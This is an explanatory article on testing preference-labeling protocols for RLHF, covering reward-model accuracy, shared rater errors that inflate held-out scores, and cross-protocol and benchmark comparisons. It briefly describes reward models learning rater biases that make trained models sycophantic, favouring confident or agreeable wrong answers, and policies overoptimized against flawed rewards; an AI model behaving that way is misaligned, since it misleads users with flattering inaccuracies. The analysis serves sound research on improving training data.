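# Reward-model and policy results as tests of a preference-labeling protocol

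## What a labeling protocol is and how its labels reach a trained model

Developers commonly train large language models on human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well under that second model. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A labeling protocol is everything that determines how those labels are made, from the wording of the question to the rule for combining several answers. The target is the property that the developer wants the labels to record, such as which response is more accurate. When developers revise a protocol, they need a way to tell whether the labels got better.

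A developer reading a batch of labels may reasonably suspect that the raters chose long, confident answers over correct ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in model outputs written in an assertive or a cautious tone, and compared the marks with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed errors, especially when the tone was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though the researchers could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers sounded more assertive.

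The developer adds a step in which raters check the factual claims with a search tool before choosing. Some of the new labels differ from the old ones, and the developer needs to find out whether they are better.

A developer can't assume that AI help makes raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of AI help on a closely related task, judging whether single sentences were accurate, and scored the raters against labels from high-quality annotators. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. When the display also gave the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round with more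 practised raters, the quotations no longer produced a measurable gain, and the fullest display lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues could measure these effects because they had trusted labels to score against, which a developer with hundreds of thousands of open-ended comparisons usually lacks for most of them.

### The parts of a protocol

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts the design decisions into how to select annotators, instruct them, validate their work and aggregate their answers. A finer division helps in judging a change to a protocol, because each of the following can alter the labels.

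- The question may ask raters to compare two responses or to grade each one alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 annotators do both on the same 720 items. When the researchers converted the grades into implied preferences, an annotator's two answers matched exactly in only 60% of cases.
- The scale decides whether a rater can call a tie. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. Developers often reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so the strength of the preference drops out.
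- Written instructions rank the considerations. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which correctness comes first and raters may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to separate responses that are otherwise tied. OpenAI's instructions for its InstructGPT model asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which, Coyne argues, leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards.
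- The interface affects how people read. When Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators a new screen with word highlighting, average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new task also asked for a ranked set of summaries instead of a single best one, and the annotators had six months' practice with the old screen, so the highlighting may not be to blame.
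- Aids supply information that the rater would otherwise lack. On the platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters see retrieved reference notes beside the responses and score each response for factual grounding before they compare the two.
- The choice of raters settles whose judgment enters the data. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Anthropic's early RLHF team, by Coyne's account, did little such filtering and picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues.
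- The combining rule turns several answers into one label. Across the full set of sentences that Jain and colleagues used, individual unaided ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. The raters and their answers were the same.

Besides its intended change to the raters' aids, the fact-checking step lengthens the task, adds a panel to the screen and may drive away the raters who work fastest. A developer who compares the new labels with the old ones is therefore comparing two whole protocols rather than just two sets of aids.

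### From one comparison to a finished policy

Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened. Response A gives the wrong year in four confident paragraphs, and response B gives the right year in one sentence. Under the old protocol, the rater picks A because of its tone. The stored record holds the prompt, the two responses, the choice and often little else, so it doesn't show why the rater picked A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that such datasets don't reliably identify the rater and usually hold no direct measure of the rater's state or of what the rater had seen before.

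The developer then trains a reward model, a model that gives every response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x,y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, usually links scores to labels. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. For each labeled pair, with y the response the rater chose, the training loss is

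loss = −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. If the model currently scores A one point below B, the label in favor of A costs it a loss of about 1.31. With A one point above B the loss would be 0.31, so training pushes A's score up and B's down. A single label moves the scores very little. But if thousands of labels favor long, confident responses, the reward model can lower its loss across all of them by scoring length and confidence highly in general.

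Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share, such as a taste for confident prose. The standard assumption, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes it, is that each pair has a fixed probability of one response being preferred and that every label is a noisy sample of it, so errors average out in a large dataset. Careless mistakes do average out if they favor both responses equally often. But if 70% of raters choose the wrong answer, A, for its tone, a reward model fitted to more and more of their labels converges on scoring A above the other response by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

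The labels finally affect the policy, the language model that writes the responses, through the reward model's scores. Developers can use best-of-n, which means sampling n responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. They can also use reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. With reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model it started as. Training then favors a change only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores for text unlike anything in that range are close to guesses. A heavier penalty limits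 the damage from the reward model's mistakes, but it also limits the gains from what the reward model gets right.

By either route, the rater's choice about the bridge makes the trained model slightly more likely to write four confident paragraphs on quite different subjects. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The policy can still learn the same tendency, but the developer has no separate reward model to check for it.

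### Why agreement between raters is not enough

The easiest way to check a protocol is to have several people label the same pairs and count how often they agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that the procedure gives the same answer when someone else repeats it. Validity is a different property, which means that the answers track the target. Annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, although high agreement is customarily taken to suggest that they share an understanding of the guidelines and that their labels can be trusted (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025).

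Raters can agree more often while being right less often. Suppose two raters check facts independently and each is right on 85% of pairs. They will agree on 74.5% of pairs. If both instead always pick the longer response, and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, they will agree every time but be right only 60% of the time. A change that leads raters to adopt the length shortcut therefore raises agreement even though it makes the labels less accurate, and a fact-checking step that breaks the habit could lower agreement.

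Real raters show a milder version of this. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether an output contained a factual error (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale), but crowdworkers still undercounted such errors compared with the researchers' own annotation. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured validity directly by planting factual errors in one response of each pair and asking three people which response was better. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of the answers, the annotators favored the intended response 76.83% of the time.

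Checking that a rater is consistent with himself doesn't show that his labels measure what the developer intended, either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test while measuring the wrong thing. In a dataset of harm ratings, they found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They say it is an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

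High agreement isn't desirable for some targets. Coyne argues that when labels should record what a population prefers, disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to capture. Labeling for accuracy is easier, because there is a fact for the raters to agree on.

Developers turn to training results because agreement is inconclusive and expert checking is slow. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract for preference data (one small example costs around $500,000) in which the buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. The buyer ultimately wants a better model, but improvement in the model is a weaker basis for judging the labels.

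### Three things "the protocol works" can mean

A developer who reports that the fact-checking step works may be claiming that its labels are closer to the target, that they train better models, or that they give more value for the money. One of these claims can be true without the others. More accurate labels may train a worse model if the protocol is so slow that the developer can collect only a fraction as many, or if the labels cover fewer kinds of prompt. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with AI-generated labels, spending the same annotation budget once on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and once on 50,000 prompts with one label each.

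A more accurate protocol can also be faster. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators who compared outputs recovered known differences in quality better, and in less time, than annotators who scored the outputs against expert-written rubrics. The effect of a protocol on costs is often harder to determine. Unaided raters in the first experiment by Jain and colleagues produced 25.2 ratings per paid hour. The next round averaged 14.2 across ten experiments, nine of which gave raters aids. The slower pace can't be attributed entirely to the aids, because the average includes the unaided group and the round used only sentences on which the AI was less confident.

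Developers rely on three main tests of trained models. Held-out accuracy is the share of labeled pairs excluded from training for which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. In an overoptimization test, developers optimize a policy increasingly strongly against the reward model to find when true quality stalls or falls even as the reward model's score keeps rising. A test of policy quality compares the responses of finished policies, often by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's.

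Held-out accuracy comes nearest to testing whether the labels match the target better, provided that the test labels come from an independent standard, such as checked answers, whose errors don't arise from the protocol under test. If the test labels come from the same protocol, the reward model scores well partly by reproducing that protocol's mistakes. Overoptimization tests help show whether the labels train better models by measuring how far a policy can be optimized against the reward model before its actual quality falls. Policy quality tests that claim most directly, though the judge may share the raters' preference for confident prose. None of the three measures cost. To compare value for money, the developer has to give both protocols the same budget, covering rater hours and the search tool, and then compare what they produce.

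## Reward-model accuracy on held-out labels from the same protocol

The developer who added the fact-checking step now has a batch of new labels. The easiest way to test them is to set aside one pair in ten at random, train a reward model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out pairs. This is a same-protocol test because the training and test labels come from the same protocol. A high score shows that the reward model can predict the raters' choices, but the test doesn't measure whether those choices were right.

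When raters have a habit, such as choosing confident prose, that makes them wrong on a recognizable kind of pair, the reward model learns it because training fits the model to their choices. The test labels come from raters with the same habit, so they are wrong on the same kind of pair. When the reward model repeats the raters' mistake on a test pair, it matches the label, and the developer counts a correct answer. In the bridge example, a reward model gains a point for preferring the four confident paragraphs with the wrong year over the single sentence with the right year.

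### The agreement formula

Let a be the share of test pairs on which the reward model prefers the truly better response, and q the share on which the label does. The developer observes neither. For each pair, let e_model be 1 if the reward model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define e_label likewise for the label. Because each pair has only two responses, the model and label agree when both are right or both are wrong.

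The probability that both are wrong is the average of e_model × e_label. By the definition of covariance, this is

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)(1 − q) + Cov(e_model, e_label).

The probability that both are right is 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − q) + P(both wrong), which simplifies to aq + Cov(e_model, e_label). Adding the two gives

measured agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2Cov(e_model, e_label).

The covariance is positive if model and label tend to be wrong on the same pairs, and zero if their errors are unrelated. With zero covariance, the formula becomes

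measured agreement = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(q − 1/2),

so random label errors pull the score toward 50%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* works through a case with 1,000 items, in which a classifier is right on 80% of them and the reference labels on 90%, with unrelated errors. The counts give agreement on 740 items, so the classifier appears to be 74% accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find the same pull when they model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin on some of the pairs. The more coins the rater flips, the closer his agreement with an expert comes to 50%.

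Errors that a reward model shares with the held-out labels raise its measured accuracy. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect old one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test detects 80% of true cases and the old test detects 50%. If the two tests miss patients independently, comparing them gives the new test's true sensitivity, 80%. But if their results among diseased patients have a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity is 96%.

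An identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), which rests on the same algebra, shows how much sharing it takes for the score to exceed the truth. In the notation used here,

measured agreement − a = 2 × P(both wrong) − (1 − q).

Accuracy on the held-out labels overstates the reward model's true accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the labels' errors, and understates it when the model repeats fewer than half.

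### Two protocols and two misleading scores

Suppose that the longer response is the correct one in 60% of pairs. Protocol A's raters choose the longer response 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Protocol B's raters choose the correct response 75% of the time, whether or not it is longer. (All the figures are invented.)

Protocol A's labels are right on 58% of pairs. The rater correctly picks the longer response on 54% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) and correctly picks the shorter one on 4% (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). Reward model A learns to score the longer response higher every time, so it is right on 60% of pairs and matches the label on the 90% where the rater chose the longer response.

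Reward model B picks the correct response in 80% of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to length and to the raters' errors. It can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on because random mistakes average out over many pairs. The held-out labels are correct for 75% of pairs. Model and label are therefore both right on 60% of pairs (0.8 × 0.75) and both wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.25), so the model agrees with 65% of the held-out labels.

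| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the labels (q) | 58% | 75% |
| True accuracy of the reward model (a) | 60% | 80% |
| Agreement if errors were unrelated | 51.6% | 65% |
| Addition from shared error | 38.4 points | 0 points |
| Same-protocol accuracy | 90% | 65% |

A developer who relied on the bottom row would choose protocol A, which leads by 25 points there but produces the worse labels and the worse reward model.

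The 38.4 points come from pairs in which the longer response is wrong. These are 40% of all pairs, and protocol A's raters choose the longer response in 90% of them, so model A and its labels are both wrong on 36% of all pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 16.8% (0.4 × 0.42). The difference, 0.192, is the covariance, which the formula doubles. Model A repeats 86% of its labels' errors, and model B repeats 20%. A reward model that always preferred the correct response would score 58% on protocol A's test labels, 32 points below a model that only compares lengths.

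A developer who somehow knew q might try to correct the score. If the errors are unrelated, the formula gives

a = (measured agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

For protocol B this is 0.40/0.50, or 80%, which is correct. For protocol A it is 0.48/0.16, or 300%. The developer can see that 300% is impossible, but milder sharing gives a wrong answer that looks plausible. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations of several published corrections from medicine. All of them performed poorly when the new test and the reference were positively correlated, a case they weren't designed for.

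### How the reward model absorbs a bias

The example simply assumes that model A learns length, but ordinary training would take it there. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, work out what a model learns from labels that contain errors. Applied to the choice between a longer and a shorter response, where x stands for whatever the model can detect about the pair, their result is

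P(rater picks longer | x) = P(longer is correct | x) + P(rater wrongly picks longer | x) − P(rater wrongly picks shorter | x).

If length is all the model can detect, it learns from protocol A's labels that the longer response is preferred with probability 0.60 + 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.90. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer response therefore scores log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 higher than the shorter one, compared with 0.41 higher under correct labels. Gruber and colleagues point out that a larger sample does not reduce this kind of bias.

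Random errors also distort the fitted scores, but they do less harm. Protocol B's raters choose the correct response 75% of the time, so a reward model that could recognize the correct response would score it about 1.10 higher than the other. Flawless labels would make this gap much larger, but a comparison of two responses only requires the correct one to score higher.

A bias can enter the reward even if it affects only some of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* derives the effect for raters who work under stress, although the algebra holds for any systematic shift. Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer a response in the absence of the bias, f the fraction of labels made under biasing conditions, and δ the shift in probability under those conditions. The average preference in the data is then

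p̄ = p₀ + fδ,

and an exact Bradley-Terry fit changes the score difference by

Δr = log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

If 20% of labels shift by 15 points from an even split, p̄ is 0.53 and Δr is about 0.12. The same three-point shift from 90% changes the score difference by 0.39, because log-odds rise faster near certainty. A shift of 0.12 hardly matters for one pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, it gives one style of response a steady advantage, which optimizing the policy can enlarge.

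The derivation shows what would happen if such a shift existed. The claim that stress produces one is a hypothesis. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and the paper has no data on the size of the effect in real preference labels.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a more familiar bias, the tendency to prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief. They show that a single measure of the raters' bias determines whether the fitted reward favors agreement over correction. They contrast this with rewards from unit tests or a proof checker, which favor wrong answers only if someone specified the checker badly. A reward model trained on preferences can favor wrong answers while fitting its data perfectly, in which case the developer should expect high held-out accuracy.

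Real datasets contain patterns of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train all four reward models in the study, and found that surface features were over-represented among the responses people chose. A reward model can learn such a feature as a rule of thumb, and a random split carries the same imbalance into the test set. The imbalance doesn't prove the raters were wrong, since a longer answer may well be better.

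### Random splits and new raters

Random splitting helps detect memorization, because a model that had only stored its training pairs would fail on new ones, but it doesn't reveal errors shared by the training and test labels. Both sets come from the same raters, instructions and screens, so they contain the same errors in about the same proportions. A bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of agreement with the raters.

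An extreme case makes this plain. Suppose that a software fault reverses every label in the dataset. The reward model learns to prefer the worse response, and it matches the reversed test labels as often as it would have matched the original ones. The score doesn't move. (In the formula, replacing a with 1 − a and q with 1 − q leaves the measured agreement unchanged.)

A stricter design holds out raters, so that nobody who labeled a training pair labels a test pair. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tried this on three language-understanding datasets. They compared a model's accuracy on examples from groups of five annotators, whose work was excluded from training, with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA and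 MNLI, it was lower in roughly half the cases, by as much as 10 and 5 points respectively.

New annotators may just have written harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set without enlarging it. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and hardly at all on MNLI. This suggests that on the first two datasets, much of the model's difficulty came from not having seen the annotator's other examples, which a random split would have included in training. But these annotators wrote whole questions, which leaves far more of their personal style in the data than choosing between two responses does.

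Preference data show a smaller effect. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the preferences of unseen labelers with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9) and those of labelers in the training set with 72.4% (±0.4). Labelers' personal quirks seem to account for about three percentage points of accuracy. OpenAI presented the result as further evidence that its models were not simply overfitting to its training labelers, which is fair as far as individual labelers are concerned.

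The experiment can't remove errors that all the labelers had in common. OpenAI had screened and trained its team of about 40 contractors, given them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and the labelers made mistakes independently, that rate would mean that each was right about 84% of the time, and a reward model that matched them 72.4% of the time would be right about 83% of the time. But both agreement rates would be the same if each labeler instead picked the longer response 84% of the time, regardless of which was correct, and the model picked it 83% of the time. In that case, if the longer response were correct in 60% of pairs, the model would be right only 57% of the time.

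Instructions are a likely source of errors that raters share, because every new rater reads them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks whose instructions had shown crowdworkers a few sample questions. The wording that recurred most often in each benchmark's samples appeared, on average, in 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions that the crowdworkers then wrote. For two of the benchmarks, the wording was much rarer in questions collected without samples in the instructions, so the instructions were at least partly responsible.

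The effect on measured performance was moderate. On the seven benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues used for training, the smaller models averaged 56.4 on test items with the familiar wording and 52.4 on the rest (as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100). For larger models the averages were 54.8 and 53.4. Here too the crowdworkers were writing questions, so the figures don't carry over to preference labels, but instructions can bias those labels in the same way. If the longer response wins in every worked example in the guidelines, a new team of raters will learn to prefer longer responses, just as the old team did. The developer's search tool poses a similar risk, because a page with the wrong opening date for the bridge will mislead raters on either team.

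Hiring more people doesn't solve the problem either, and raters who share conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, and they provide about as much information as 48 independent judgments. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters, so the 48 is only an illustration.

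The same circularity can arise when AI judges replace raters. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that assess long research reports, takes its preference labels from AI judges' scores and acknowledges that other AI models might do well on such labels for circular reasons. In response, it reports that classifiers sharing no architecture or training data with the judges also show consistent relative rankings. This rules out one cause of shared error, but the classifiers and judges could still both favor longer reports. It also reports that people verified all the labels, which is stronger evidence because it bears on whether the labels are correct. Even so, the three annotators with doctorates who ranked the reports for each task reached only 63% agreement at first, and about 85% after discussing their answers.

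### What the test can establish

The same-protocol test is sound for a narrower claim. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for a dental disease, makes this distinction for X-rays. Experts' readings of an X-ray are an adequate standard for a system that claims to find what is visible on that X-ray, but not for one that claims to detect the disease, which may be present without showing. Similarly, a developer can properly report that a reward model predicts the raters' choices 72% of the time. If the target is what those raters like, that may be most of what the developer wants to know. The circularity is a problem when the target is accuracy or another property the raters can misjudge.

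A score well above chance also shows that the labels follow a learnable pattern that links responses to choices and holds on new pairs, which reward modeling requires. If the score is near 50%, the developer has reason to check for broken data, such as responses attached to the wrong prompts or a team of raters clicking at random. Scoring batches separately helps locate the fault. For example, if a fifth of protocol A's test labels became coin flips, the reward model's score would fall from 90% to 82%, and a drop of that size after a change of vendor is a good reason to contact the vendor.

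Low accuracy can also have causes other than poor labels. Raters with a search tool choose based on web pages that are not in the reward model's input, so their labels may be harder to predict than worse labels based on length and tone, which are in the text.

If the reward model and the labels disagree on 10% of pairs, their true accuracies can differ by at most 10 points. The developer can therefore conclude from a high score that the reward model is about as accurate as its labels, however accurate those are. For protocol A, the two accuracies are 60% and 58%. If he also has checked answers for a modest sample of the labels, the same-protocol score becomes much more useful, because he can roughly estimate both accuracies.

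### Why scores on different labels cannot be ranked

A developer can't tell whether the old protocol or the new one is better by training a reward model on each and comparing their held-out accuracy, because each model is scored against its own protocol's labels. Even a perfect reward model would score 58% on protocol A's labels and 75% on protocol B's. The shared error also differs between protocols, and the developer can't measure it without an independent standard.

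Better test labels can raise the score even if the reward model hasn't improved. Suppose that protocol B's raters improve from 75% to 85% accuracy on the test set, while the reward model stays the same and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. The reward model's measured accuracy rises from 65% to 71%.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that models' test scores depended on which labels served as the answer key. They had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five task designs that differed only in whether the two questions shared a screen and in which order they came. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across designs. The researchers trained models on the labels from each design and tested every model on labels from all five, which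 covered the same tweets. When tested on labels from the single-screen design, models predicted offensive language worse than average but predicted hate speech better than on any other design's labels.

In the same experiment, models tested on labels from the design they had trained on did no better than models from other designs, which is evidence against assuming that a model always does best on labels from its own protocol. The five designs shared their definitions, tutorial and recruitment, which may have left little design-specific error for a model to learn, and errors common to all five would have raised every score alike. Kern and colleagues could not check for shared errors because hate speech has no agreed true answers. Giving raters a search tool, or breaking their habit of choosing the longer response, changes the labels far more than changing the order of two questions does,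 so the scores could be more misleading.

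## Reward-model accuracy on labels from other sources

A developer can't rank two reward models by their scores on different sets of labels, but can score both models on the same set. Each protocol already has held-out labels, so the developer can test each model on both sets without collecting more.

### Scoring each model on both sets of labels

In the invented example, protocol A's raters usually pick the longer response and protocol B's raters pick the correct response three times out of four. Suppose both teams label the same pairs. The four accuracies are:

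| | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 90% | 55% |
| Reward model B | 55% | 65% |

Reward model A always picks the longer response, which is correct on 60% of pairs. B's labels are correct on 75% of pairs, regardless of length. Model A therefore matches B's labels on 55% of pairs, because both are right on 45% and both are wrong on 10%. Reward model B picks the longer response on 56% of pairs, and a similar calculation shows that it matches A's labels on 54.8%.

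The useful comparisons are between models within a column, where the labels are the same. Model A leads by 35 points on A's labels, but model B leads by 10 on B's, which shows that the protocols measure different things. If both protocols recorded the same target and made only unrelated mistakes, the agreement formula implies that the more accurate model would lead in both columns. Noisy labels would narrow its lead but would not reverse it, except by chance in a small test set.

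The table doesn't show which protocol is right. The same four numbers could come from a task in which raters decide which of two packing lists is more complete, and the longer list always is. A's labels would be right on 90% of pairs and model A on all of them. B's raters would be following something else, such as a neat layout, that points to the longer list on 60% of pairs, and model B would be right on only 56%. Protocol A would then be much better, but every cell would be the same, so no calculation on the four cells can distinguish this situation from the original one. Averaging each row, for instance, puts model A ahead by 72.5% to 60% in both.

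The developer would learn more if model B were more accurate on both protocols' labels. It would then predict the choices of A's raters better than the model trained on their own labels, which could happen if B's raters make similar choices with fewer mistakes. That would be a reason to prefer protocol B, although the two teams of raters might share a bias, or B might have supplied more labels.

The developer can also use the comparison to choose which pairs to spend money checking. In the example, the two sets of labels disagree on 46% of pairs, and only those pairs can make one protocol more accurate than the other. B's label is right on about 68% of them, so checking a hundred would probably be enough to show which protocol is more accurate.

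### Two reward models at Meta

Meta's tests of its reward models for Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 chat model, come close to a crossed table. Raters labeled some comparisons for helpfulness and others for safety, under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each purpose. It tested the models on 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch of labels and on public datasets. The figures below are percentages. SteamSHP-XL is an outside reward model from the team that built the Stanford dataset of Reddit preferences.

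| Reward model | Meta helpfulness labels | Meta safety labels | Anthropic helpfulness labels | Anthropic harmlessness labels | Stanford Reddit labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Meta safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 65.2 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |

Each of Meta's two reward models is more accurate than the other on its own labels, by 7.0 points for helpfulness and 1.7 points for safety. On those labels, each is also more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 58.6% for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety.

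Meta's helpfulness model scored higher on all of the outside human labels shown here than on Meta's own helpfulness labels. Because test sets differ in difficulty, these scores don't show that the model predicts Anthropic's or Stanford's raters better than Meta's. On Meta's own helpfulness labels, it was right 80.7% of the time when raters had called one response significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, so the same model scores higher on a set with more clear-cut pairs. Meta had also included public preference data in the training set, so the outside labels were not entirely new to the model.

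Meta suggested that its models did best on their home labels because helpfulness and safety can conflict. A rater judging safety may reward a refusal that a rater judging helpfulness would reject, without either making a mistake. SteamSHP-XL is an extreme case. Random guessing would match about half of Anthropic's harmlessness labels, but SteamSHP-XL matched only 34.2%, because it had learned a consistent preference that often ran against harmlessness.

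Meta's comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, because Meta's test sets also contained Llama 2-Chat's responses, a kind of text that only Meta's reward models had trained on. In the invented example, both teams label the same pairs, which removes this advantage.

### Skywork's experiment with search and AI tools

A public benchmark lets the developer test both protocols on the same labels, which neither protocol produced. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores to compare three ways of labeling preference data, the most elaborate of which resembles the developer's fact-checking step. They started from a reward model trained on data they had already filtered, then added newly labeled data.

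| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus attributes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

An AI model wrote the attributes, which covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, which qualities a good response should have, and how to judge that particular pair. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts. For coding tasks, they asked an AI model to run the code and verify the result. They could consult AI assistants on other tasks but remained responsible for the final label.

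The same annotators worked in all three conditions, so differences between people can't explain the results. Annotators who saw the same pairs three times might have remembered their earlier answers, so Liu and colleagues gave them three separate subsets, matched for task type, objectivity and controversy. But one subset might contain better training material than the others, so they trained a reward model on each subset before the experiment. The final scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

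The 0.4-point gain from raw labeling is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between subsets, so it can't be distinguished from noise. The attributes and guidelines added 0.7 points to raw labeling, only slightly more than that difference. The full protocol added another 2.1 points. Even if the choice of subset accounted for 0.6 of those, 1.5 would remain, so this last step is the only one with a clear effect.

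Even the 0.6 covers only part of the possible noise, because training the same model twice on the same labels can also give different scores. Liu and colleagues say a 0.1-point gain in another experiment may be due to this kind of randomness. A few repeated runs in each condition would have shown how much the scores varied. If the annotators worked through the conditions in the order the table lists them, practice would also have favored the full protocol.

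The last step introduced AI assistants and rules for using them along with the search engine, so its gain can't be attributed to the search engine alone. In Skywork's main pipeline, AI judges label most of the training pairs and see similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The experiment left the rest of the pipeline unchanged, so some of the 3.2 points may reflect how well the human labels guided the AI judges. A developer who trains directly on raters' labels might see a different gain.

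### Benchmarks have labeling protocols too

Benchmark labels can also contain mistakes, and a reward model can score higher by repeating them, even if its developer had no part in the labeling. Skywork's result may be affected because its annotators used AI assistants and some benchmarks use AI judges, which may make similar mistakes.

RewardBench, a widely used set of 2,985 comparisons, contains both human and AI labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) separated the two kinds within the benchmark's hardest chat category and compared the paper's best reward model with an earlier one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The Skywork model led by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three with GPT-4's labels.

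Wang and colleagues point out that Skywork's training data included pairs judged by GPT-4 and suggest that the model learned to imitate GPT-4's judgments. This explanation is plausible, though it also makes their own model look better. The subsets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in the source of their labels, so the breakdown alone doesn't prove the explanation. Having people relabel the GPT-4 subsets would test it directly. If the large gap shrank on the new labels, GPT-4's labels would be the likely cause.

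The same thing could have happened in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment. Suppose an annotator follows an AI assistant's advice to prefer a polished but wrong response, and the benchmark contains the same error because a similar AI model labeled it. The annotator's label would then add an error to the training data that raises the benchmark score. An average over benchmarks can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

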